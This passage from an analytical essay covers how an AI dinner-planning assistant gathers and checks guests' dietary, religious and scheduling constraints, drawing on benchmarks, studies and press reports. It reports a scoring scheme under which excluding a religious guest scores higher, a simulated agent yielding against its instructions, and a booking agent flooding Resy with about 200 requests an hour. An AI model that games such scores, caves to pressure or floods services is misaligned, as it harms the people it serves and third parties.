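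One of OpenAI's examples shows how to make questions easy to answer. A user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant lists what it intends to book, including its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, then asks for a single confirmation. For the invented dinner, the assistant could write, "I don't know whether Guest A eats meat, so I've chosen a place with good vegetarian and halal main courses. Shall I book it?" The user can reply with one word, or correct the assumption if they know more about the guest's diet.

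In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also includes third parties, such as Guest A, among those whose plausible preferences should guide how the assistant interprets an instruction. It wants the assistant to assume that users have goals similar to those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. That assumption is about the user, and a reasonable user wants everyone at the table to be able to eat, so the assistant shouldn't assume that the guests are average too and eat steak.

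Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own model judged that about 76% of its answers complied with OpenAI's rules. The prompts were selected to produce both failures and successes, and the models are now old, so this figure doesn't measure how often current models comply in everyday use. Even so, a developer who wants an assistant to ask about guests should test whether it does.

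### When a guest bears the cost of a mistake

An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, and the person both knows the goal and suffers if the assistant gets it wrong. In the hypothetical dinner, the user answers the assistant's question, but Guest A is the one who goes hungry if the assistant makes a mistake. This separation affects the calculation in three ways.

The user may not know what Guest A eats. If there is an even chance that the user will reply "no idea", the effect on the thresholds is the same as doubling the penalty for asking, so asking is best only when p is between 4% and 33%. At p = 0.50, asking is worth 6.75, and the assistant should book the safe restaurant.

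A confident wrong answer from the user is worse than no answer. Suppose that when a colleague has a dietary requirement, the user mistakenly says "eats anything" 10% of the time. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that Guest A has a requirement, hearing "eats anything" lowers it to about 9%. The steakhouse is the better choice only if the probability is below 6%, so the assistant should book the safe restaurant whatever the user says, and asking doesn't help. The question would be worth asking only if the user overlooked a real requirement no more than about 2% of the time, and few people know their colleagues' diets that well.

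The user may also care less about the loss than Guest A does. REVOIR uses the user's score and lets the user set the penalty for asking a question. A user who enjoyed the steak with six happy colleagues might give the evening 5 points even though Guest A ate only bread. With 5 in place of −40, asking isn't worthwhile until p reaches 50%, the same threshold as if the assistant could cancel the booking and fix the mistake. If a user who dislikes interruptions set the penalty at 3, the assistant would never ask about Guest A.

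Developers could limit this by assigning a large default loss to violating a guest's hard constraints, which a general setting such as "fewer questions" wouldn't reduce. The user could still decide to go ahead after learning about a particular guest's requirement. That seems a fair compromise, because someone who asks for fewer questions hasn't decided that a colleague can go without dinner.

Corrections are less reliable too. Acting first works for REVOIR when the user notices a mistake and says so. At the dinner, the user may see nothing wrong with the steakhouse. Guest A may not find out where the team is eating until it's too late to change the booking, or may keep quiet out of politeness. Whether to book first and cancel later therefore depends heavily on how likely Guest A is to speak up in time.

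| Chance that Guest A speaks up before the deadline | Asking beats booking the steakhouse when p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 0% | 2% |

Even a 10% chance that nobody points out a mistake lowers the threshold from 50% to 15%, because an uncorrected mistake, though rare, does so much harm. Free cancellation is a good reason to reserve the safe restaurant early, but a weak reason to risk booking the steakhouse unless someone who knows what Guest A eats, most reliably Guest A, will see the booking in time to correct it.

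## Asking the affected people themselves

In the invented dinner, the user may wrongly tell the assistant that Guest A "eats anything", which Guest A could correct in one line. If the assistant decides an answer is worth an interruption, it can get one in four ways. The user can ask the guests, or the assistant can write to each guest privately, ask everyone in a group chat, or ask software that answers for a guest. The choice affects how many requirements guests reveal and who hears about them.

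### Through the user or in private

The user could message the team, "Any food issues for Friday?", and pass on the replies. Guests know who is asking, and the assistant doesn't need their contact details. But the user has to do work they had delegated, and the answers lose detail when the user relays them. If the user reports that "Guest B can't do Fridays, some religious thing", the assistant still doesn't know when Guest B is free or what he could eat on another evening. A guest who would rather not discuss faith or illness with a colleague may just say everything is fine.

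If the assistant asks each guest privately, they can answer in their own words without the rest of the team seeing. The assistant can also follow up, for instance by asking Guest C whether she would eat a vegan dish at a steakhouse. However, seven people have to read a message, and the user must first agree to let the assistant write to colleagues. The most likely failure is that some guests won't reply, because they will take the message for spam or forget it.

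Writing privately seems to help people raise awkward things. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* is a study of a form that patients fill in before seeing their family doctor. The form's specific questions sometimes brought out problems that patients found hard to voice. One patient with lupus had hesitated to mention that a pain might come from her liver, because she didn't want to seem to be telling the doctor what to think. Guest C may be just as reluctant to seem to dictate the restaurant. The evidence is qualitative, though, and patients have more reason to fill in a form than guests have to answer a colleague's software.

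### In a group chat or through the guest's own agent

One message in a group chat reaches everyone, and one guest's answer may encourage another to speak, but everyone also sees every answer. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) warns that preferences are harder to identify in groups, where an agent has to follow what members tell each other as well as what they tell it. Hierarchy, mutual influence and groupthink add to the difficulty. If the manager writes "steak, obviously!" and three people agree, Guest A may keep quiet about a dietary restriction and eat only the side dishes.

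An assistant in the chat can also pick up preferences without asking. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model extracts what each person thinks of each restaurant, and then which feature of the restaurant explains that opinion. Identifying the right feature is important because "Not the grill again" could be a complaint about the price, the smoke or the lack of halal meat, and only the need for halal meat would be a hard constraint.

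Guests may one day have their own agents to answer such questions. Guest B's agent could reply within seconds that Friday is impossible and Thursday is fine, without giving a reason. But its information could be out of date, or it could disclose more than he would. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent replied for each participant in conversations with two simulated colleagues. In one script, the agent has to respond to a colleague who suggests an Airbnb that is "a bit on the pricey side". Any candid answer hints at what the participant can afford, just as "she only eats kosher" would reveal more than is needed to choose a restaurant.

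For the hypothetical dinner, asking people privately is probably the best default, preferably after the user has told the team to expect a question. The group chat is fine for choosing between two dates that already work for everybody.

### How to word the question

The assistant should ask all seven guests the same question. If it asks only Guest B about kosher food, it reveals what it has inferred about him, and it learns nothing about the four guests for whom it has no evidence.

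The assistant should also ask about requirements rather than religion. "Are you Jewish?" is intrusive, and the assistant still wouldn't know from a yes whether Guest B needs a kosher kitchen. Asking what people don't eat and which times don't work covers him, as well as a vegan, someone with coeliac disease and a parent who has to be home by nine.

The question "Is there anything you don't eat, or any time that doesn't work?" has the right breadth, but the word "anything" may discourage answers. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) compared the effects of doctors asking patients whether there was "anything else" or "something else" to discuss. Twenty family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania took part. Among patients who had arrived with more than one concern, 90% said yes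 to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to the summary *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns*. The "something" question eliminated more than three quarters of cases of unmet concerns, while the "anything" question did about as well as no extra question. Neither question made visits longer.

*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, describes "something" in a question as favouring a yes answer and "anything" as favouring a no. If the same holds for dinner invitations, the assistant should avoid yes-or-no questions containing "anything". It could ask "What don't you eat, and which times don't work for you?", which is just as broad and makes it easier to mention a problem. However, patients in a consultation want to be heard, and they were answering aloud, so the wording could matter much less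 in a written message to a busy colleague.

Including examples in the question may also help. *Concerns raised by people treated for head and neck cancer* compared patients who had a 57-item list of possible concerns before their consultation with patients who didn't. Those with the list raised 2.5 more concerns on average. Only 67 patients took part, and the researchers didn't assign all the consultants at random, so some of the difference may come from the doctors. A dinner message needs only four or five examples, which should include times and venues as well as food. If the list mentions only diets, Guest B might think his Fridays aren't relevant.

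A broader question will also bring in more minor preferences, such as a dislike of coriander, so the assistant should ask which answers are firm instead of guessing from how strongly a guest words them. It is also worth asking separately whether a guest could eat at a place that serves others the food or drink they avoid, since two vegans may disagree about a steakhouse.

Finally, guests should know that an AI is asking, on whose behalf, and who will read the reply. In the invented example, the message might run:

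"I'm an AI assistant organising Friday's team dinner for your colleague, and I'm asking all seven guests the same questions. What don't you eat or drink? Would anything make a place or time difficult for you, such as meat, alcohol nearby, a late finish or a Friday? Which of these are firm? You don't need to give reasons. Your colleague can see your reply, but the rest of the team can't. If I don't hear from you by Wednesday, I'll choose a place with vegan and halal main courses, and you can still tell me if it doesn't work."

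A guest who doesn't want to write to software can then speak to the colleague directly. If the user only needs to know which restaurants suit everyone, the assistant could promise to pass on just that, as long as it does keep the guests' other answers from the user. How long it keeps the answers is another question.

### What silence means

Some guests won't answer, and most people accept whatever default the organiser has set. *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices* (2021) reports on three conferences that randomly gave people one of two online registration forms. The default was a non-vegetarian buffet on one form and a vegetarian buffet on the other. *Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance* puts the effect of vegetarian defaults, in this and similar trials, at dozens of percentage points. Many of those people can't have had a strong preference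 for the lunch they ended up with. An assistant that books a steakhouse and hears nothing from six guests would therefore be wrong to record them as content with the choice.

Silence can even raise the probability that a guest has a requirement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Guest A can't eat at the steakhouse, and 60% of guests without a requirement reply. If 90% of guests with a requirement reply, because they have something to report, silence lowers the probability for Guest A to 20%. If only 40% of them reply, because they find it embarrassing, silence raises it to 60%. The assistant doesn't know which reply rate is closer to the truth. With the payoffs used earlier for Guest A, it should book the safe restaurant in both cases, which is the fallback its message announced.

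A safe menu doesn't help with Guest B's Fridays, though. If he doesn't reply, the assistant should ask the user to speak to him before it confirms the booking.

An assistant needs to interpret a polite answer as carefully as silence. "Don't worry about me, I'll find something" usually means there is a problem. If the assistant asks Guest C again whether she is sure, she will probably give the same reply, but she may find it easier to choose between two restaurants that would be equally convenient for everyone else.

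### GroupTravelBench: how much do agents find out by asking?

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that plan trips by talking to a group. It has 650 trips within China for groups of two to six, and draws on 3,718 anonymised profiles of real users and on real places and ticket prices. Language models play the 2,748 travellers, each of whom has about 23 preferences on food, sights, transport, hotels, budget and pace. In 56% of the trips, at least one traveller wants a food that another wants to avoid.

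Each preference has one of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid or reject. Each traveller starts by mentioning one to three preferences and volunteers no others. They answer when the agent addresses them by name, and they object if someone proposes something that breaks a must or a reject. They never use the labels, so the agent has to infer the strength from their tone. "Absolutely not" signals a reject, and "I'd rather not" an avoid.

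The benchmark keeps three tables for each traveller: the original preferences, which the agent can't see; what the agent believes so far; and the real preferences after any compromise the traveller has accepted. At the end, Cheng and colleagues calculate recall, the share of entries in the third table that also appear in the second.

| Model | Preferences found | Fairness | Valid plans | Quality of the process |
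|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54 | 8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 48 | 1% | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52 | 7% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 45 | 12% | 62 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 26% | 49 | 3% | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 22% | 48 | 0% | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 21% | 42 | 1% | 44 |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 18% | 49 | 1% | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B (instruct) | 18% | 42 | 1% | 23 |

Fairness is the worst-served traveller's score as a percentage of the best-served traveller's. A separate model graded the process, including how well the agent asked questions and handled conflicts.

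At most 12% of any model's plans were valid, but this matters little for a dinner because none of the nine validity checks concerns anyone's preferences. A valid plan must pass all nine, which include having a hotel for every night and transport for every move across a city. Missing local transport was by far the most common error.

The recall figures are more worrying. GPT-5.1 recorded less than a third of what the travellers wanted, although it came second for the quality of its process and nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro at interaction and handling conflicts. An assistant can therefore seem attentive to everyone in the chat and still miss most of their requirements. The agents had 15 to 25 rounds of conversation, depending on the difficulty of the trip, but GPT-5.1 used 8.9 on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.3, so running out of rounds doesn't explain the missed requirements. Qwen3-30B averaged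 half a round, so it usually planned the trip without asking anything.

The models found a smaller share of people's preferences in larger groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 76% in groups of two but 57% in groups of six, and the other models fell to about 25%. The invented dinner has seven guests, but planning it takes far fewer facts from each person than planning a week's holiday. Recall also gives a mild liking for museums the same weight as a refusal to eat something. These rates therefore don't show how often an agent would miss a dietary rule.

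The set-up makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5.1, which dates from November 2025, ran without step-by-step reasoning, unlike most of the others. A smaller DeepSeek model played all the travellers, which may have made them easier for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to understand.

The travellers are also more candid than real guests. They answer specific questions truthfully, in a tone that matches how strong the preference is. A real guest who never eats pork might say "I'd rather not have pork, if that's OK", and an agent trained on this benchmark would record a mild dislike. The whole group also sees every answer, so the test can't show whether people would be franker in private.

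Cheng and colleagues forbid agents from asking vague questions such as "Anything else to add?" and tell them to ask about one to three specific things at a time. That fits the medical evidence on specific questions, but it means an agent can discover only what its form has fields for, and the form has none for holy days, seating or being near people who drink. An agent that filled in every field for Guest B would still not know about his Fridays, so a dinner assistant should end with an open question that uses the words "something else".

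### When breaking a rule loses two points

Copying the benchmark's scoring into a dinner assistant would be dangerous. A plan gains 2 points for satisfying a "must" and loses 2 for breaking a "reject", while weaker preferences count for 1 point each. The agent is told to maximise the total across all travellers.

Suppose two travellers must eat at a restaurant famous for its pork, and a third refuses to eat pork for religious reasons. If all three eat the pork, the plan gains 4 points and loses 2, for a total of 2. Skipping the restaurant scores 0. The agent can also split the group, losing 1 point for each extra subgroup. Sending the third traveller to eat elsewhere therefore scores 3. Excluding the religious guest scores higher than finding another restaurant for all three, unless the alternative earns more than 3 points, and breaking the guest's religious rule scores higher than skipping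 the restaurant.

Agents may also ask a traveller to give up any preference, including their rejection of an option. The benchmark marks some travellers as willing to compromise, and they tend to agree when asked, up to twice each. This is ordinary negotiation when the preference is a matter of taste, but an assistant shouldn't ask a guest to accept food their religion forbids, because the request puts pressure on them in front of the group.

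This design suits a test of holiday planning. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a traveller refuses Hunan cuisine and a few temples, and people do compromise on such things. But a dinner assistant needs a fifth strength for hard constraints, and a way of combining answers that respects it.

### Agents that speak for people

Some researchers let agents discuss the plan on people's behalf. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) gives each agent a background, a personality, preferences and goals for the trip. The agents take turns searching for information, questioning one another and proposing an itinerary, and the others vote on each proposal. The meeting ends when every agent in turn says it is satisfied with the current plan. Kikuta built the system mainly to study how such agents behave, but a person can also join the meeting, and the paper suggests using agents to represent friends who can't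 attend.

Kikuta ran 50 three-agent meetings at each of three levels of conflict. When the agents' preferences were aligned, average satisfaction with the final plan was 8.9 out of 10, and 0.7% of participants rated it 4 or less. When somebody had to compromise, the average fell to 7.1, and 11.3% of participants (about 17 of 150) rated the plan 4 or less.

One of them was an agent called Elena. The other two kept rejecting her proposals, and one urged her to wrap up. She agreed to a plan that she later scored at 3, although her instructions had told her not to declare herself satisfied merely because the discussion was going in circles. In another meeting, a third agent noticed that Noah's proposals kept failing and drafted a plan that included what he wanted. A group of agents, like a group of people, can therefore pressure a minority into agreeing or accommodate what it wants.

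Speaking order also mattered. When preferences conflicted, the agent who spoke first had fewer proposals accepted than the others, and most of its successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites the opposite risk, that groups of agents favour whoever speaks first. Neither bias should determine whether Guest C gets dinner.

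Forster and colleagues propose a more formal arrangement, with tourism as their main example. Separate agents represent travellers, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as local residents or the environment. The traveller types a request. The system's designers establish beforehand what the other parties value, through surveys, interviews, joint design sessions or written personas. Each agent then submits a ranked list of options, with reasons if it can give them, and a voting rule combines the lists. No agent can see another's instructions, which makes tactical voting harder. The traveller also learns how far the result meets each party's aims.

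Nobody has yet tested this design, and Forster and colleagues admit that existing systems wrongly assume that people's values fit into neat, fixed policies. A dinner guest could have an agent of this kind, based on the guest's own answer to a question. To save computing time, the system may skip an agent whose aims it has met consistently in recent requests. That would be a mistake for dinner guests, because Guest C is still vegan even if the last three restaurants had something for her.

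### What entitles a simulated guest to stand in for a real one

An agent that Guest B has set up and instructed has a clear claim to speak for him, because he chose it, he can correct it, and it may know things that the user doesn't. But it has only the authority he gave it, so an agent allowed to share his free evenings can't waive his rule about food unless he has allowed that too.

A simulated guest that the user's assistant creates has none of these claims, and it can't reveal more about the real guest than the records behind it. *AgentGR* (2026) uses a language model to summarise each group member's past behaviour in a profile and condense that into keywords, which then guide an agent that simulates the member. If Guest D's requirement has left no trace in the records, her simulation will accept the pork whether or not the real Guest D eats it. Because a yes is equally likely in both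 cases, by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the assistant's estimate. It may still look like an answer from her, particularly if it comes with a cheerful sentence in her name. Where the records are thin, the model will fill the gaps, quite possibly with assumptions about what is typical of people like her.

Kikuta's satisfaction scores share this weakness. A language model produced them by rating each plan against the persona's goals. They show whether a plan fits the persona, but Kikuta reports no comparison with real travellers, so it is unknown whether the persona represents any real person.

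People often simulate each other in this way. A friend who says "she'd hate that place" is roughly predicting her reaction, and few would call that presumptuous. Sometimes an assistant can't ask the person, as when it is planning a surprise party for her. Simulating her is then better than overlooking her preferences, because it can lead the assistant back to an old email of hers. Both uses are fair because the friend and the assistant can treat their predictions as guesses.

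Simulating a guest becomes a problem when the assistant treats its guess as consent. If a simulated Guest C, like Elena, gave in so that the meeting could end, the record would show that Guest C agreed to the steakhouse, although nobody had asked her. A sensible rule is to let a simulated guest raise objections but never withdraw them. An objection gives the assistant a reason to look for another restaurant or write to the real guest, but approval leaves the real guest's requirements as uncertain as before.

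## Checking an option against vegan, kosher and halal rules

Suppose three guests in the invented dinner reply to the assistant's message. Guest C is still vegan. Guest B keeps kosher and eats out only in restaurants under rabbinic supervision. Guest A eats only halal food and wants no alcohol in it. The assistant can't check these requirements from an ordinary menu, which lists a few ingredients and a price, because the rules also cover how an animal died and what else the cook used the pan for.

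For each label, the assistant has to check the dish, the kitchen and the occasion, and the occasion is easy to forget. Supervised kosher restaurants normally close for the Sabbath, so on a Friday at 8 there would probably be nowhere for Guest B to eat even if he were free. If the dinner fell in Ramadan and Guest A were fasting, a meal that began before sunset would be unsuitable however carefully it was prepared.

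### Ingredients that menus leave out

Gelatine sets mousses, panna cotta and many sweets, and most of it comes from pig skin or from cattle hides and bones. Traditional parmesan is made with calf rennet, which curdles the milk. Other cheeses are too, though many cheesemakers now use a microbial version. Thai and Vietnamese cooks often season vegetable dishes with fish sauce. Cooks add wine to risottos, stews and pan sauces, and the menu may not mention it.

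Gelatine, calf rennet and fish sauce all rule out a dish for Guest C. Wine sometimes does too, because some winemakers clear it with egg white, milk protein or a substance from fish bladders. For Guest A, wine is clearly forbidden, fish sauce is normally fine, and whether gelatine is allowed depends on the animal and how it was slaughtered. Guest B may eat anchovies, but he would want a certified fish sauce because nobody can tell which fish are in a sauce by looking at it.

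### How the kitchen prepares the food

"Beef" on a menu doesn't show who slaughtered the animal or how, so the assistant should mark the dish as unknown for Guest A until it has evidence. Some Muslims accept kosher meat because the method of slaughter resembles their own, but observant Jews don't accept halal meat, because kosher slaughter requires a trained Jewish slaughterer and an inspection of the carcass.

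Guest B's vegetables aren't kosher if they come from a pan that fried bacon, because in Jewish law a hot pan absorbs the taste of what it cooks and passes it on. The cook must also check leafy vegetables for insects. For Guest A, the usual worry is a grill or fryer also used for pork. Many vegans accept a shared grill if the cook cleans it first, but some would rather eat something else.

A vegan dish therefore need not be kosher or halal. Mushrooms braised in a vegan wine suit Guest C but not the other two. Without the wine, Guest A can probably eat them, but Guest B still can't because of the pans. A vegan menu is a sensible place to start looking because it avoids many problems, including meat, gelatine, fish sauce and any mixing of meat with milk, but the assistant still has to check for wine and supervision.

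### What a certificate covers

A certificate can settle many of these questions at once. An outside body inspects a product, supplier or kitchen and allows it to display a mark. The assistant needs to know which of the three the mark covers. A butcher's halal certificate covers the chicken, but not the wine the chef adds. The Vegan Society's trademark on a packet of pastry doesn't cover the butter a cook brushes on top.

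Guest B needs the restaurant itself to be certified kosher. A "kosher-style" sign usually means that the restaurant serves Jewish deli food, such as pastrami and pickles, without kosher supervision. Certificates expire, and certifiers sometimes withdraw them, so the certifier's current list is better evidence than a photograph of a certificate on a review site.

Certifiers also disagree with one another. In Britain, the Halal Monitoring Committee rejects meat from stunned animals, while the Halal Food Authority accepts some forms of stunning that the animal could survive. The same chicken can therefore be halal for one Muslim guest and not for another. Some Jewish and Muslim authorities have held that processing turns gelatine into a new substance, so its animal origin no longer matters, but most large certifiers don't accept this for gelatine made from pork. Muslim scholars also disagree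 about rennet from calves that were not slaughtered by the Islamic method.

An assistant has no authority to settle these disputes. It should record the standard that the guest follows, such as "no stunned meat" or "avoids pork and alcohol, otherwise flexible". If the guest hasn't given one, whether a disputed ingredient is acceptable is unknown, and only the guest can answer that, not the chef.

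### One risotto under three sets of rules

Suppose a menu lists "seasonal vegetable risotto, white wine, parmesan". The assistant marks each part of the dish "pass" if the evidence shows that it meets the rule, "fail" if the evidence shows that it doesn't, and "unknown" otherwise. The whole dish fails if any part fails, is unknown if no part fails but at least one is unknown, and passes only if every part passes.

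| Part of the dish | Vegan (Guest C) | Kosher (Guest B) | Halal (Guest A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and vegetables | Pass | Unknown: insects | Pass |
| Stock and cooking fat | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| White wine | Unknown | Fail | Fail |
| Parmesan | Fail | Fail | Unknown: rennet |
| Pans and kitchen | Unknown | Fail | Unknown |
| Whole dish | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The three guests can't eat the dish, each for a different reason. Guest C can't eat the parmesan. Guest A can't have the wine, because some of the alcohol stays in the food after cooking and Guest A asked for none. Guest B needs wine and cheese that were made under kosher supervision. A restaurant without supervision has little reason to stock these, and its pans would make the dish non-kosher anyway.

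If the kitchen agrees to leave out the wine and parmesan, the result for Guests A and C becomes unknown, because the stock might contain chicken and the cook might finish the rice with butter. One phone call could change both results to passes. It couldn't change the result for Guest B, so the assistant shouldn't bother the staff with questions about him.

A different Jewish guest, who avoids only pork and shellfish, could probably eat the original risotto, including the parmesan. If the assistant had relied only on the label "kosher", it would have been wrong about one of these two guests.

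### Software that checks ingredients

Developers can write many of these rules as a program and use it to check a language model's suggestions. In *Scalable and Explainable Diet Recommendations via Answer Set Programming*, Vozna, Monaldini and colleagues describe a diet adviser that works this way. The programmer supplies facts about people and recipes, along with rules for combining them, and a solver finds the menus that break no rule.

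Their program accepts a recipe if it meets the person's vegetarian requirement and the solver finds no listed allergen or disliked ingredient that conflicts with the person's profile. If nobody has recorded that a recipe contains gluten, the recipe passes for someone who can't eat gluten. That may be acceptable with a carefully maintained recipe database, but it would be dangerous with restaurant menus, which omit most ingredients. The program also leaves a course empty when no recipe suits the person, which is worth copying.

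*Halal-NeSyNet* (Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya, 2026) describes a system that uses ingredient lists to classify packaged foods as halal, non-halal or *mushbooh*, an Arabic term for doubtful. The third label allows for missing information. Gelatine, rennet and E471, a common emulsifier, can come from more than one source, so the system treats them as doubtful unless the list gives an acceptable origin.

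An ingredient's origin has to be stated next to that ingredient in the list. If a biscuit contains "shortening (certified plant-based palm oil), emulsifier: E471", the words "plant-based" describe only the shortening, and the emulsifier's origin is still unclear. Similarly, if a menu lists "gnocchi with vegan pesto", the gnocchi may contain egg.

The rules run in a fixed order:

1. A forbidden ingredient, such as pork or an alcoholic drink, makes the product non-halal.
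2. Otherwise, a halal, vegan or vegetarian tag makes it halal.
3. Otherwise, an ingredient of uncertain origin makes it doubtful.
4. Anything left is halal.

Because of this order, a risotto made with wine fails the halal check even if it has a vegan tag. But suppose the kitchen leaves out the wine and keeps the parmesan, and the menu marks the dish with a "V", as many menus do. If the assistant treated the "V" as a vegetarian tag, the risotto would pass as halal, even though some Muslims would object to the rennet in the parmesan. A restaurant's own symbol is weaker evidence than a certifier's mark, so the assistant shouldn't use it to clear a doubtful ingredient.

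The rules also include exceptions for phrases that only sound forbidden, such as "ginger beer" and "wine vinegar". Each diet needs its own list of exceptions. For example, a kosher checker couldn't reuse the one for "wine vinegar", because vinegar made from ordinary wine isn't kosher under the strict rules.

Fauzan and colleagues tested the system on 3,199 ingredient lists. Models that used only the words in each list classified about 86% correctly, with false-halal rates between 13% and 22%. Halal-NeSyNet reached 97%. A standard machine-learning method reached 96% when given the same features from the rules, so most of the gain came from the rules, not the neural network. Earlier studies that sorted ingredients into just halal and forbidden reported 99% or more, which suggests that the doubtful cases are harder to classify.

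The 97% figure is weak evidence of accuracy in a restaurant. Fauzan and colleagues generated 91% of the lists from templates and used the same rules to produce both the correct answers and the features. No certifier has audited the rules. When the researchers held back whole families of templates during training, Halal-NeSyNet's accuracy fell to about 91% and varied widely.

Their warehouse simulation better shows how an assistant might use such a checker. The system cleared 49% of the goods automatically, and 0.76% of what it cleared wasn't halal. An assistant could likewise accept the clear cases and leave doubtful dishes for a person to check.

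### What models know about food and religion

An assistant can apply written dietary rules only if it knows what a dish normally contains. The Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026) presents two open language models built mainly for Arabic, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained and tested them on subjects including Arabic cuisine and Islamic question-answering, and report strong results in both areas.

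The assistant could learn from a model like this that stuffed vine leaves sometimes contain lamb. The model can't show whether a particular restaurant uses lamb, so it is most useful for deciding what to ask.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect harmful content in Southeast Asian contexts across 53 cultural topics, including food. In one of their examples, existing filters failed to block a request that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim. On a regional benchmark, their largest model scored 79.5 out of 100 at classifying requests and 75.2 at classifying answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma, an existing filter. These scores measure how well a model separates harmful from harmless text. A pork belly recipe is harmless text, so a good filter would let it through even when the guest is Muslim.

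Their method of labelling the training data could be more useful for a dinner. A model judged each item ten times, and the researchers averaged the judgements on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). They labelled items with averages between 0.33 and 0.66 "sensitive". An assistant could ask a model ten times whether a dish is likely to contain meat stock, and mark the answer unknown if the responses conflict. Ten matching responses would be much weaker evidence than conflicting ones, because the model may be repeating one assumption about how people make risotto.

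### The superego design

An assistant also needs to check an option before booking it. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate AI agent, the "superego", that reviews the main agent's plans. The name comes loosely from Freud's term for the part of the mind that acts as a conscience.

The user chooses one or more sets of rules, such as those of a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and specifies on a scale from 1 to 5 how strictly the agent must follow each one. The main agent drafts a plan. The superego compares the plan with the chosen rules and with a minimum set of ethical rules that applies to everyone. It can then block the plan, revise it or ask the user for a decision before anything happens.

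Watson and colleagues argue that a model given too much background information may overlook a critical rule. A separate checker can deal only with the rules while the main agent looks for a good restaurant with a free table. The checker also works with existing models without retraining, and Watson and colleagues have connected theirs to Anthropic's Claude. The drawback is the extra work of coordinating the two agents.

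In the invented dinner, a plan to book a table for eight at a grill lists no ingredients, so the design's checker couldn't judge it even if it applied Jewish law perfectly. The main agent would have to attach the menu, any certificates and whatever the kitchen had told it. The checker would also need to be able to return "unknown" and send the main agent back for more evidence.

The five-point scale is convenient for the user, but one number can't describe many people's practice. A vegan who avoids honey but will sit in a steakhouse and one who eats honey but refuses to enter a steakhouse might both be a 3. A short list of what each guest will and won't accept takes longer to write but is much easier to check against a menu.

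A more basic problem is that the user picks the rules. That makes sense when the rules are the user's own, but in the invented dinner the user would be choosing a version of Jewish law for Guest B and deciding how strictly to apply it. Those settings should come from Guest B's reply. Watson and colleagues have also built a prototype marketplace where users can share and adapt rule sets. Guest B would want to know who wrote the kosher rule set, since a well-meaning amateur could easily leave out the rule about wine.

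The published tests don't show whether the superego gets dietary rules right. Watson and colleagues used HarmBench and AgentHarm, two benchmarks that test whether AI systems go along with harmful requests. They report that the superego reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the superego refused every request in AgentHarm's harmful set. A system could get these results and still approve parmesan for Guest C. A test of dietary accuracy would need real menus, guests with different standards, and correct answers from certifiers and kitchens.

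### Calling the restaurant about the unknowns

Treating "unknown" as a pass becomes riskier as the unknowns add up. If three parts of the altered risotto are unknown for Guest C, and each independently has a 90% chance of being vegan, the whole dish has only about a 73% chance of being vegan. Treating "unknown" as a fail is safer, but it would rule out almost every ordinary restaurant. Asking the cook could resolve all three unknowns in a minute.

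More online research may not help. OpenTable, a reservation service, has an AI assistant that answers questions about dietary options using menus, reviews and restaurants' descriptions. City AM's *OpenTable launches AI concierge* warns that the assistant could misread a menu. Restaurants can correct its information, but it can't find out what goes into the stock if nobody has written that down.

Some restaurants are already tired of AI callers, however. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can book restaurants, in Britain on 24 November 2026. Within days, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), based on a Guardian report, described trouble with automated requests by phone and online. Some businesses were reconsidering how much they rely on digital booking. Nobody has published figures on how widespread the problem is.

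*الذكاء الاصطناعي يعيد المطاعم إلى الوراء!*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, retells one of the Guardian's examples. Dave Strauss, co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers booking calls himself from 11 every morning. One caller had a very realistic voice, but something seemed off, so he asked whether it was a robot, and it said it was. Strauss argued with it, told it never to call again, and was a little disappointed when it didn't argue back. Jeremy King, who owns several London restaurants, said he was making them "more analogue" and that phoning could improve a customer's chances of getting a good table.

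These stories don't show that Muse caused the trouble. Kowalski (2026), in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch*, points out that nobody has confirmed which assistant was calling. He also notes that Meta's help page lists a limit of 20 Muse calls a day. That is plenty for one dinner, but a restaurant could receive a lot of calls if many users' assistants phoned around to compare menus.

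Restaurants in New York have had similar problems. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, an investor asked an AI agent for a table at a popular steakhouse, and the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour. Resy blocked his account, which he discovered when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Restaurant owners there also complained of automated bookings for the wrong number of people, including a table for five when only two came.

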